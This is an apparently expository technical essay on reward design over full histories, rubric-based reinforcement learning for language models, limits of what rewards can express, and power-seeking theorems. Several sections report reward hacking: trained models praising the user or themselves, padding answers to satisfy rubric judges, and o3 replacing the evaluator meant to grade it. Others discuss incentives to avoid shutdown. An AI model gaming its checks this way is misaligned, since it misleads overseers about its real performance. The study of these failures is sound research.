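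$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\Big(\nabla \log \nu_\theta(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t) + \nabla \log \phi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $R_{t:H}$ is the reward from step $t$ onwards, $\nu_\theta$ is the rule for updating the summary and $\phi_\theta$ is the rule for choosing an action. The same later reward trains both rules. If the coffee robot happens to record a request and later earns a reward of 1 for serving, both the recording and the serving become more likely.

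Two earlier methods instead learn a summary by predicting future observations. In five small environments, including a maze with places that look alike and a machine with hidden wear, the new algorithm's best policies had a higher median score than those of either earlier method.

The theorem bounds the squared length of the gradient, which is zero when no small change improves the policy. Averaged over $K$ episodes, it is at most of order $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$, so doubling the episode length requires $2^7 = 128$ times as many episodes to keep the same bound. Part of this growth comes from allowing a reward at every step. If the whole episode can earn at most 1, the same calculation gives $H^2/\sqrt{K}$, and doubling the length requires 16 times as many episodes. These are worst-case figures, but the learning curves did fluctuate a lot in some tasks. The usual way to reduce such noise is to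 learn an estimate of the expected future reward. Kar and colleagues leave this to future work because the estimate would have to cover every possible history.

### Learning a reward from scored trajectories

Another approach is to learn a model that splits the total score into a reward for each step, and then train the agent on those rewards. Most early work on reward modelling assumed that a person who scores a trajectory adds up independent ratings of its steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped this assumption. Their model carries a hidden memory $h$ through the trajectory and learns by minimising the squared error in the total:

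$$\sum_i \Big(G(\xi_i) - \sum_t R'(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h_{i,t+1})\Big)^2$$

$G(\xi_i)$ is the score for trajectory $i$ and $R'$ is the predicted reward for one step. They compared four neural networks on five tasks:

- Timer: a treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and earns 1 per step afterwards.
- Moving: the treasure zone moves from side to side.
- Key: the treasure earns nothing until the agent has visited a second zone to collect a key.
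- Charger: the treasure earns more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
- Lunar Lander: a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off again and hover.

The agent's visible state doesn't include the time, the key or the charge. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted total, with Lunar Lander on its own scale:

| Task | No memory | Memory, trained to output the total | Memory, trained to output step rewards | The same, with direct access to the current step |
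|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 3.15 | 7.31 | 0.61 |
| Moving | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.31 |
| Key | 7.76 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Charger | 7.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

A model can predict the total reward well but the individual rewards badly. On Timer, the model trained to output the total had an error of 101.8 on individual rewards, compared with 0.217 for the model without memory and 0.073 for the last model.

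Agents trained with the last model's rewards and memory came closest in performance to agents given the true reward and hidden information, and did better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use than the true hidden information. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the model did as badly as the memoryless model trained on clean labels.

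However, a program supplied all the labels, and the researchers knew in advance that a memory of two numbers was enough. People's scores for long conversations depend on far more than two numbers. A common approach for language models now is to have a second model score the transcript against written criteria.

### From tests to checklists

A language model's transcript is a full history, and it often gets a single score in training. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every word of that response.

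Suppose two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The wrong turns in a passing attempt get +1.73 too. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. For a task the model solves 5% of the time, all eight fail in $0.95^8$, or 66%, of groups.

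The simplest score is a single indicator, such as "the program passes its tests" or "the answer matches the correct one". This works well for mathematics and code, but it doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes work in which combining such rewards with checklist scores did better than either alone. A test is also unreliable if the model can tamper with it, as o3 did when it replaced the evaluator.

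Many tasks have no such test. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore give each prompt its own checklist, or rubric, of 7 to 20 criteria. A judge model decides whether the response meets each one. If $c_j$ is the indicator for criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A pass-or-fail test is a checklist with one criterion. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In a second version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

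They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall mark worked best, improving on a judge without a checklist by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

Much of this gain may come from the reference answers that the checklist writer could see. In a separate test on HealthBench, a model trained with a judge that had neither a checklist nor a reference answer scored 23.9%. Giving the judge only a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. A checklist written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%, and a checklist written with one raised it to 35.9%. The weights contributed little. Training on only the essential criteria gave 34.9% and training on all criteria gave 37.2%,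 but removing the importance labels gave 38.8%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) builds the checklist more carefully. Several models each write a checklist, another model keeps only the items that most of them agree on, and the reference answer must satisfy every essential item.

### Weighted sums, vetoes and interactions

One checklist in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending a safe dose. The important ones are explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction, showing the steps and using the patient's data. Interpreting one of the test results is optional, and the pitfall is failing to warn about overcorrection. The weights add up to 5.3.

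An answer that does everything except recommend a dose scores $4.3/5.3 = 0.81$. An answer that gives the dose, the formula, the reason and the warning, but skips the other three items, scores $3.6/5.3 = 0.68$. The first answer gets the higher reward although it doesn't answer the question.

Systems also differ in how they count faults. *RAR^2* (2026) subtracts the weight of each fault and divides by the positive weights only. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the weight of each fault the response avoids and divides by all the weights. With positive weights totaling 3 and one fault of weight 1, an answer that meets every criterion but commits the fault gets 2/3 under the first rule and 3/4 under the second. An empty answer gets 0 under the first and 1/4 under the second. For any one prompt, the second score is a fixed multiple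 of the first plus a constant, so GRPO's comparison within a group cancels the difference. The choice matters only if another step alters the scores, such as a rule that turns negative totals into zero.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also uses a weighted average, but only to choose the better response in each pair. A judge scores each response on each criterion 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. If a program can check the criterion, the method averages the judge's score with the program's result, which counts as 0 or 100. It then keeps the 40% of pairs whose responses differ most on at least one criterion and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring response.

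With 130,000 prompts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 71.4% to 75.3% on FollowBench, where a response must satisfy every constraint in the instruction. Removing the programs reduced the score to 73.8%, and removing the judge instead reduced it to 73.6%. The source of the checklists mattered more. A model wrote them after seeing responses of varying quality, and using checklists written from the instruction alone reduced the score to 72.8%.

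Other systems add a veto, a gate for faults that nothing should offset. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the checklist reward by the indicators of its anti-cheating criteria:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{j \in \text{resist}} s_j$$

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines a veto with a test. If $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the weighted share of positive criteria met, the reward is

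$$R = \alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rub}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A confirmed pitfall cancels both parts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest range of rules. Besides a weighted sum and vetoes, it reduces the extra reward for scoring above a threshold on one criterion, stretches the differences between high scores, and adds interactions between pairs of criteria. The paper describes these rules only in words, but an interaction could take the form $c_{XY} I_X I_Y$, as in the coffee example.

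With over 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples, they raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score across seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. They didn't test the combining rules separately, so it's unclear which ones helped. They also found that different kinds of criteria conflict. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by about 6 points each, so they trained on instruction following first and creative tasks second.

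### Meeting the criteria without doing the work

Huang and colleagues noticed early in training that the model was exploiting particular criteria. They examined responses with unusually high scores, collected the recurring tricks and built a filter that gives zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or contains praise of itself. This prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs. The checklist method for pairs had a similar problem, since models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. Its developers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the model to address the request directly and without off-topic material.

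Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the apparent progress was false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models check the results. For each criterion, let $N$ be 1 if the training judge has just begun to give credit for it, and $J$ be 1 if all three checkers reject that credit. The exploitation rate is then

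$$\frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the false credits, the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the response only implied, or gave credit because the response addressed the right topic, though it didn't make the required claim. The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

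Checking with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also found a cheaper warning sign. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the checklist. This gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the checkers' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

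In ordinary training, a judge's biases are hard to separate from its sound judgements. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

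The model began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it started exploiting a bonus for particular words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. It exploited a bias earlier when the rewarded feature had appeared more often in successful responses at the start of training. Biases toward features that are common in successful responses are therefore probably the most urgent to look for, though this pattern is based on only six runs.

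An accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the checklist is incomplete. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% went to verified correctness or to things the answer should leave out.

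*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make the criteria harder to exploit by scoring each group of responses on a random subset of them, so that fixed templates get high scores less reliably. If the criteria have equal weights and the subset always has the same size, the average reward for any response is unchanged. A policy that exploits the full checklist would still be optimal, so any benefit must come from making such a policy harder to find during training.

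### The same criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares rules for combining scores by training Qwen3-4B on medical checklists using GRPO, with three 300-step runs per rule. It measures coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and appropriateness, the score on physicians' criteria held out of training. A weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

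Their alternative, ProRubric, divides the checklist into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the response meets all its criteria. If $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight. In the bicarbonate example, suppose one group contains the formula, the dose, the reason and the warning, and the other contains the rest. The answer without a dose now scores $1.7/5.3 = 0.32$ and the shorter answer still scores 0.68.

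Grouping also changes which criteria are worth learning. If three equally weighted criteria are worth 0.6 in total, a model that learns to meet one of them gains 0.2 under a sum, however often it meets the other two. Under the product, it gains $0.6 \times 0.2^2 = 0.024$ if it meets each of the other two 20% of the time, and $0.6 \times 0.9^2 = 0.486$ if it meets each 90% of the time.

ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care. The judge uses this description to give one verdict per group.

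Before any training, the researchers measured what each scoring rule rewards by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while the grouped score changed by −0.3 and the ProRubric score by +2.2. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the weighted sum by +0.3, the grouped score by −1.4 and the ProRubric score by −5.8. A designer can run this check on any scoring rule with little compute.

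After training, the results were:

| Scoring rule | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark, original wording | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
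| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the strict product isn't essential. Under all the better rules, no criterion earns a fixed amount by itself. With the single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses got identical scores, so the model learned nothing from them. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

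A weighted sum also lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute such losses to criteria missing from the checklists, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to summing the criteria's scores. The medical results only partly support the second explanation. With the wording fixed, a better scoring rule recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered no more. Its answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material for another group still earned more reward. Missing criteria may explain much of the remaining loss, but Mahmoud and colleagues haven't yet tested this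 by adding them. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, without any reward, gave an appropriateness of 66.3, higher than any of the scoring rules did.

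## What history-based rewards cannot express, and what they leave open

A designer can assign any number to any full history, but the agent still maximises an average of those numbers, and some goals can't be written as an average. Rewards on histories are also too flexible, because for any behaviour there is a reward that fits it.

### Why a coin toss never comes out best

Suppose the coffee robot has one cup left each evening, and Ann and Ben both want it. The designer thinks the fair solution is to toss a coin. Let $\pi_A$ be the policy of serving Ann and $\pi_B$ the policy of serving Ben. If the robot follows $\pi_A$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_B$ otherwise, each full history has the probability

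$$P(h_n \mid \text{mix}) = p\,P(h_n \mid \pi_A) + (1-p)\,P(h_n \mid \pi_B)$$

Multiplying by $R(h_n)$ and adding up over all histories gives

$$V(\text{mix}) = p\,V(\pi_A) + (1-p)\,V(\pi_B)$$

No reward on a single evening can make a fair coin toss strictly better than both always serving Ann and always serving Ben, because a weighted average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages. If serving Ann is worth 3 and serving Ben is worth 1, the coin toss is worth 2, so the robot always serves Ann. If both are worth 1, the coin toss is also worth 1, and the robot loses nothing by giving Ann the cup every evening.

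The same holds for any random behaviour by an agent that remembers its history. The agent could make all its random choices before the episode and then follow a fixed plan, and at least one of the possible plans has an expected reward at least as high as the average.

An agent that forgets its earlier choices can gain by randomizing. If it must choose $a$ or $b$ twice, can't tell the two occasions apart, and earns 1 only if its choices differ, then always choosing $a$ or always choosing $b$ earns 0. Tossing a coin once to pick between these two policies also earns 0, as the formula requires. But tossing a coin on each occasion earns 1/2 on average, because it sometimes produces sequences such as "$a$, then $b$", which neither fixed policy can produce. DReST gets agents to choose randomly in this way, by scoring several episodes together and hiding the earlier ones from the agent.

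The designer of the coffee robot can more simply put the coin toss into the history. If the robot tosses a real coin and observes the result, the reward can be 1 for serving whoever the coin picked and 0 otherwise. Only the first toss should count, because otherwise, if Ann's desk is closer, the robot might keep tossing until the coin picks her.

No such trick works when the goal concerns the agent's own probabilities. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for the policy's entropy, the same measure of randomness that the DReST experiments use for neutrality. With this bonus, the mixture strictly beats both fixed policies. A reward on histories can't reproduce the bonus, because a history records what the agent did but not how likely it was to do something else.

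### Averaging before or after

Some goals apply a formula to each episode and then average the results, while others average first and then apply the formula. Let $G$ be the number of doors the painting robot paints red on a two-door car, and let $f(0) = f(2) = 1$ and $f(1) = 0$. The average of $f(G)$ is the share of cars with matching doors. If the robot paints half its cars all red and half all blue, this share is 1. The average number of red doors is 1, though, so applying $f$ to the average gives $f(1) = 0$. Only the average of $f(G)$ is the expected value of a reward on full histories.

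History-based rewards can express some attitudes to risk but not others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. A cautious designer can replace the total $G$ with its square root, so that the safe policy scores $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and the gamble averages $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. The square root of the total is still an ordinary history-based reward.

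A Markov reward can't do the same in general. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount is at least 0.5, any Markov reward whose totals rank all trajectories in the same order as the original totals differs from the original only in scale and starting point. No such change reproduces the square root, which makes the best choice depend on earlier earnings. An agent that already has 100 should take the gamble, which is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{111} + \tfrac12\sqrt{100} = 10.27$, over the safe option, which is worth $\sqrt{105} = 10.25$. The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including those impossible in a particular environment. If the agent never returns to a state it has left, the designer can sometimes build the right Markov reward by hand, but that reward may not suit any other environment.

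History-based rewards also can't express a penalty for variance between episodes. Suppose one policy always earns 0, another always earns 10, and the designer scores policies by their average earnings minus 0.4 times the variance. The two policies have zero variance, so they score 0 and 10. An even mixture of them has a variance of 25, so it scores $5 - 10 = -5$. No history-based reward can rank the mixture below both policies, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

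Thresholds on probabilities fail for a similar reason, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose a robot should deliver a parcel with a probability of at least one half, and the designer doesn't care about any reliability beyond that. Let $V_1$ be the value of always delivering, $V_0$ the value of never delivering and $V_{1/2}$ the value of an even mixture. The designer wants

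$$V_1 = V_{1/2} > V_0$$

But $V_{1/2} = \tfrac12(V_1 + V_0)$, which is less than $V_1$ whenever $V_1 > V_0$. A reward of 1 per delivery therefore makes the robot keep spending effort on reliability that nobody needs.

Goals that combine several expected rewards mostly have the same problem. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express such a combination only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum, which rules out maximising the lowest of several scores. In the coffee example, the worse-off customer's chance of a cup is 0 under either fixed policy and 1/2 under the coin toss, so letting the reward depend on history doesn't help.

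History-based rewards also cannot express strict priorities, such as "minimise the risk of an accident, and use deliveries only to break ties". If a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each delivery and a penalty of 1,000 for an accident, it will accept any extra accident risk below 1 in 1,000 to make one more delivery. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller but never zero.

A designer who needs such a goal has to change the algorithm. Skalse and Abate point to existing methods for strict priorities and for constraints. They also suggest that an agent could learn several expected rewards separately, then adjust its policy to increase any smooth function of them.

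### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what was possible as well as on what happened. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must keep the option to return, even if it never uses it. The event "people could still have switched the agent off", from the discussion of shutdown, is also modal.

A reward on histories cannot depend on facts that the histories do not record. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by going through a door. In one building the door stays open, and in another it locks behind the robot. The designer wants the delivery only where the robot can get back. If the robot delivers the parcel and never tries the door again, its history is the same in both buildings. Its history is also the same in both if it stays where it is. A fixed reward on histories must therefore rank delivering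 and staying the same way in both buildings, so it is wrong in one of them.

Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind for Markov rewards. An ordinary reward can express any modal task in a single known environment, but no single reward can express the task in every environment unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible. To write the reward for one environment, the designer may have to list every state from which the agent can get back, although an agent that learns about its surroundings is supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

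A fractional indicator helps only partly. Suppose the delivery is worth 1, losing the way back subtracts 2, and the designer's model gives a 30% chance that the door locks. The delivery is then worth $1 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.4$. This is the right average, but the correct value is 1 in a building where the door stays unlocked and −1 in one where it locks. If the robot can see a lock on the door, the history contains better evidence and the reward can be more accurate.

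Modal goals are worth this trouble when the designer's model may be wrong. An agent trained in a simulator to avoid unsafe states may pass close to them, and a small error in the simulator could then cause an accident. Telling the agent to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin. The temporal logic usually used for rewards can't state such a goal, because its formulas describe only what happens. Computation tree logic, another temporal logic, can also describe what else could happen.

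### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective. They define an objective as an ordering of policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can. The reward values themselves don't matter because, as Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it helps to produce.

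This standard is stricter than making the right policy optimal. Subramani and colleagues chose it because training often doesn't find the best policy, so the reward should also rank suboptimal policies correctly. They consider only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone.

For all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, it is known whether the first can express every objective that the second can. Rewards on whole trajectories rank fairly high in expressiveness. They include Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic formulas as special cases, and are exactly as expressive as a Markov reward whose total the designer passes through an arbitrary function $f$ before averaging.

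The proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different total. For example, let action $a$ earn 1 and action $b$ earn 0, with a discount of 0.1. The sequence $a, b, b, a$, followed only by $b$, has the total 1.001, whose digits match the actions in order. Since each total identifies one trajectory, the function $f$ can assign that trajectory any value the designer wants. But such an $f$ may give very different values to nearly equal totals, so the equivalence has little practical use, and Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with restrictions on $f$.

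Functions of a policy's whole distribution over trajectories are more expressive, since they can include thresholds and variances. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is practical to optimise in general. Among the more usable ones there is no overall winner. Each of the following five can express some objective that the other four can't:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | What it can't do |
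|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected discounted reward from the machine | Let the score jump after a tiny change in the policy |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | Put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment |
| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward per step | Count differences that occur only early on |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function of the expected total | Rank painting robots by their share of matching cars |
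| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected total minus a penalty based on action probabilities | Prefer both matching cars to both mismatched ones |

An agent that leaves a room with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step produces the jump in the first row. The formula "eventually leaves" is true with probability 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$ and with probability 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$. A discounted reward of 1 for leaving can't separate the two cases so sharply. With a discount of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, its expected value is about 0.01.

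The last two rows can be derived algebraically. If a robot paints the left door red with probability $x$ and the right door red with probability $y$, the expected total of any Markov reward has the form $c + ax + by$. The share of matching cars is $xy + (1-x)(1-y)$. Policies with equal values of the first expression lie on straight lines, while those with equal values of the second mostly lie on curves, so no function of the expected total ranks policies correctly. Regularisation adds one term per door, so the two matching cars still have the same combined score as the two mismatched ones.

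Subramani and colleagues also point out that goals beyond the upper limit must violate at least one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Preferring the coin toss and setting a threshold on deliveries both violate independence, while strict priority for safety violates continuity. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether these goals are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. The coin toss seems a good reason to doubt the axioms, at least when the history leaves out how the robot made its choice.

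### A reward for every policy

Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, however strange, and multiply together the indicators of "the agent did what $\pi$ prescribes" at every step:

$$R_\pi(h_n) = \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} I_{a_t = \pi(h_t)}$$

A history-based reward can make a policy $\pi$ optimal by assigning 1 to histories that follow $\pi$ and 0 to the rest. If $\pi$ pours every cup of coffee on the floor, a robot that does this is optimal, and one that serves a customer in a tenth of its episodes earns only 0.9 on average. Skalse and Abate note that even a Markov reward is enough for a policy that depends only on the current state.

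Every deterministic behaviour maximises some reward over histories, so the claim that an agent does this is not enough to predict what it will do. The claim becomes informative only if it also restricts the reward, for instance to rewards that are simple or that ignore most of the history.

Rohin Shah used this point against a popular argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose a trader will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. After three trades, the trader has the original fruit and three pennies less. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it would act as if it maximised expected utility. Some people concluded from this that it would pursue goals in the way that makes advanced AI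 dangerous.

Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, he objected that any behaviour, even just twitching, is consistent with maximising some utility function. Going round the circle is a mistake if the trader's utility depends only on the fruit and money at the end, but if it can depend on the whole history, the trader might value completing the circle.

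One answer to Shah is that training won't produce such a trader, because developers reward results and an agent that wastes pennies gets worse ones. This is a good reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it relies on a fact about how people train AI that doesn't follow from the theorems. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. He objected only to deriving this from coherence.

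### Rewards on what the agent sees and on what it does

A more ambitious approach is to count the rewards for which each behaviour is optimal. Even if any behaviour is optimal for some reward, certain behaviours may be optimal for most rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, environments whose next state depends only on the current state and action. They found that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to keep their options open.

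"Most" means most of the shuffled versions of a reward. Suppose going left leads to one outcome and going right gives a choice of three. There are 24 ways to assign the values 5, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes. The 5 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so three quarters of the shuffled rewards favour going right.

Alexander Turner later extended the counting to rewards on histories, using an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel per step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions don't change what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control. With a 100 × 100 image and 50 steps, flipping pixel 1 first leads to one sequence of images, while flipping pixel 2 first leads to $10^{196}$ possible sequences, because the agent has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps. For any reward on histories of images, flipping pixel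 2 first is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 first under at least $10^{196}/(10^{196}+1)$ of the reward's shuffled versions.

The result depends on what the reward may take into account. With a 2 × 2 image and 50 steps, the counts are:

| The reward depends on | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Shuffled rewards that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1, or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
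| All images seen | 1 | $4^{49} \approx 3 \times 10^{29}$ | Nearly all |
| The final image only | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| All images and all actions | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | No tendency either way |

(Turner counts 16 final images in the second row. But 50 flips always leave an even number of pixels changed, so the agent can reach only 8.)

In the last row, the tendency to survive disappears. A dead agent can still press any of the four buttons at every step. The presses don't change the image, but they produce different histories, and a reward that depends on actions can value each history differently. Every reward that favours pixel 2 is then paired with a shuffled version that favours pixel 1. This symmetry holds in deterministic environments; random ones are harder to analyse.

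Histories as defined here include actions, so the last row applies to them, but this doesn't make history-based rewards safe. Nobody would use a reward picked at random from that row, because it would produce behaviour that looks like random twitching. The rewards that designers write ignore most of the history. For example, "one point per requested cup" gives the same score to millions of histories that differ only in how the robot moved around the kitchen, and a robot that has been switched off can't serve any cups.

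### Do the counts predict anything?

Designers write short, structured formulas, and shuffling a short formula usually produces a long one. For example, "more coal is better" is a simple goal, but a shuffled version that assigns arbitrary values to different amounts of coal may need a table as large as the environment. If training favours simple goals, counting each shuffled version equally gives the wrong probabilities.

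Turner responded by shuffling only the weights in a formula. For example, a game-playing agent's reward might be a weighted sum of the iron and coal it holds at the end. If either weight is positive, a well-trained agent gathers that resource, which requires staying in the game. If both are negative, it discards its resources and has no incentive to avoid losing. Whether the agent seeks resources therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose. Since people usually reward agents for getting things, this version supports the original worry better than the enormous numbers for the pixels do.

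Another weakness is the assumption that agents follow optimal policies. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped this assumption and showed that similar tendencies arise whenever a decision-making process is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Turner has since described the pixel results as correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies aren't optimal and a reward function mainly serves to update the policy during training.

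Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to the theorems of 2021:

- They don't reach the conclusion that matters. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save whales. Avoiding shutdown is also a long way from disempowering humanity.
- The threat might be easy to remove. Replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most rewards favour going there.
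- Shuffled values say little about real agents. Somebody who values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100 wasn't close to having the two numbers swapped. Listing more crimes increases the number of shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

The Dreamland objection exposes the same weakness as the last row of the pixel table, where useless button presses give a dead agent as many possible histories as a living one. One possible reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't care which sheep it counted. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that accepting it means no longer counting states. The outcome then depends on which differences the agent cares about, which the theorems take as given.

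Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable models will understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it does under pressure to score well. Under such pressure, o3 replaced the evaluator that was supposed to grade it.

The objections weaken general predictions about what most agents will want, but they don't affect calculations for a particular reward. For example, the incentive to disable an off switch followed from one robot's expected rewards, without counting other reward functions.
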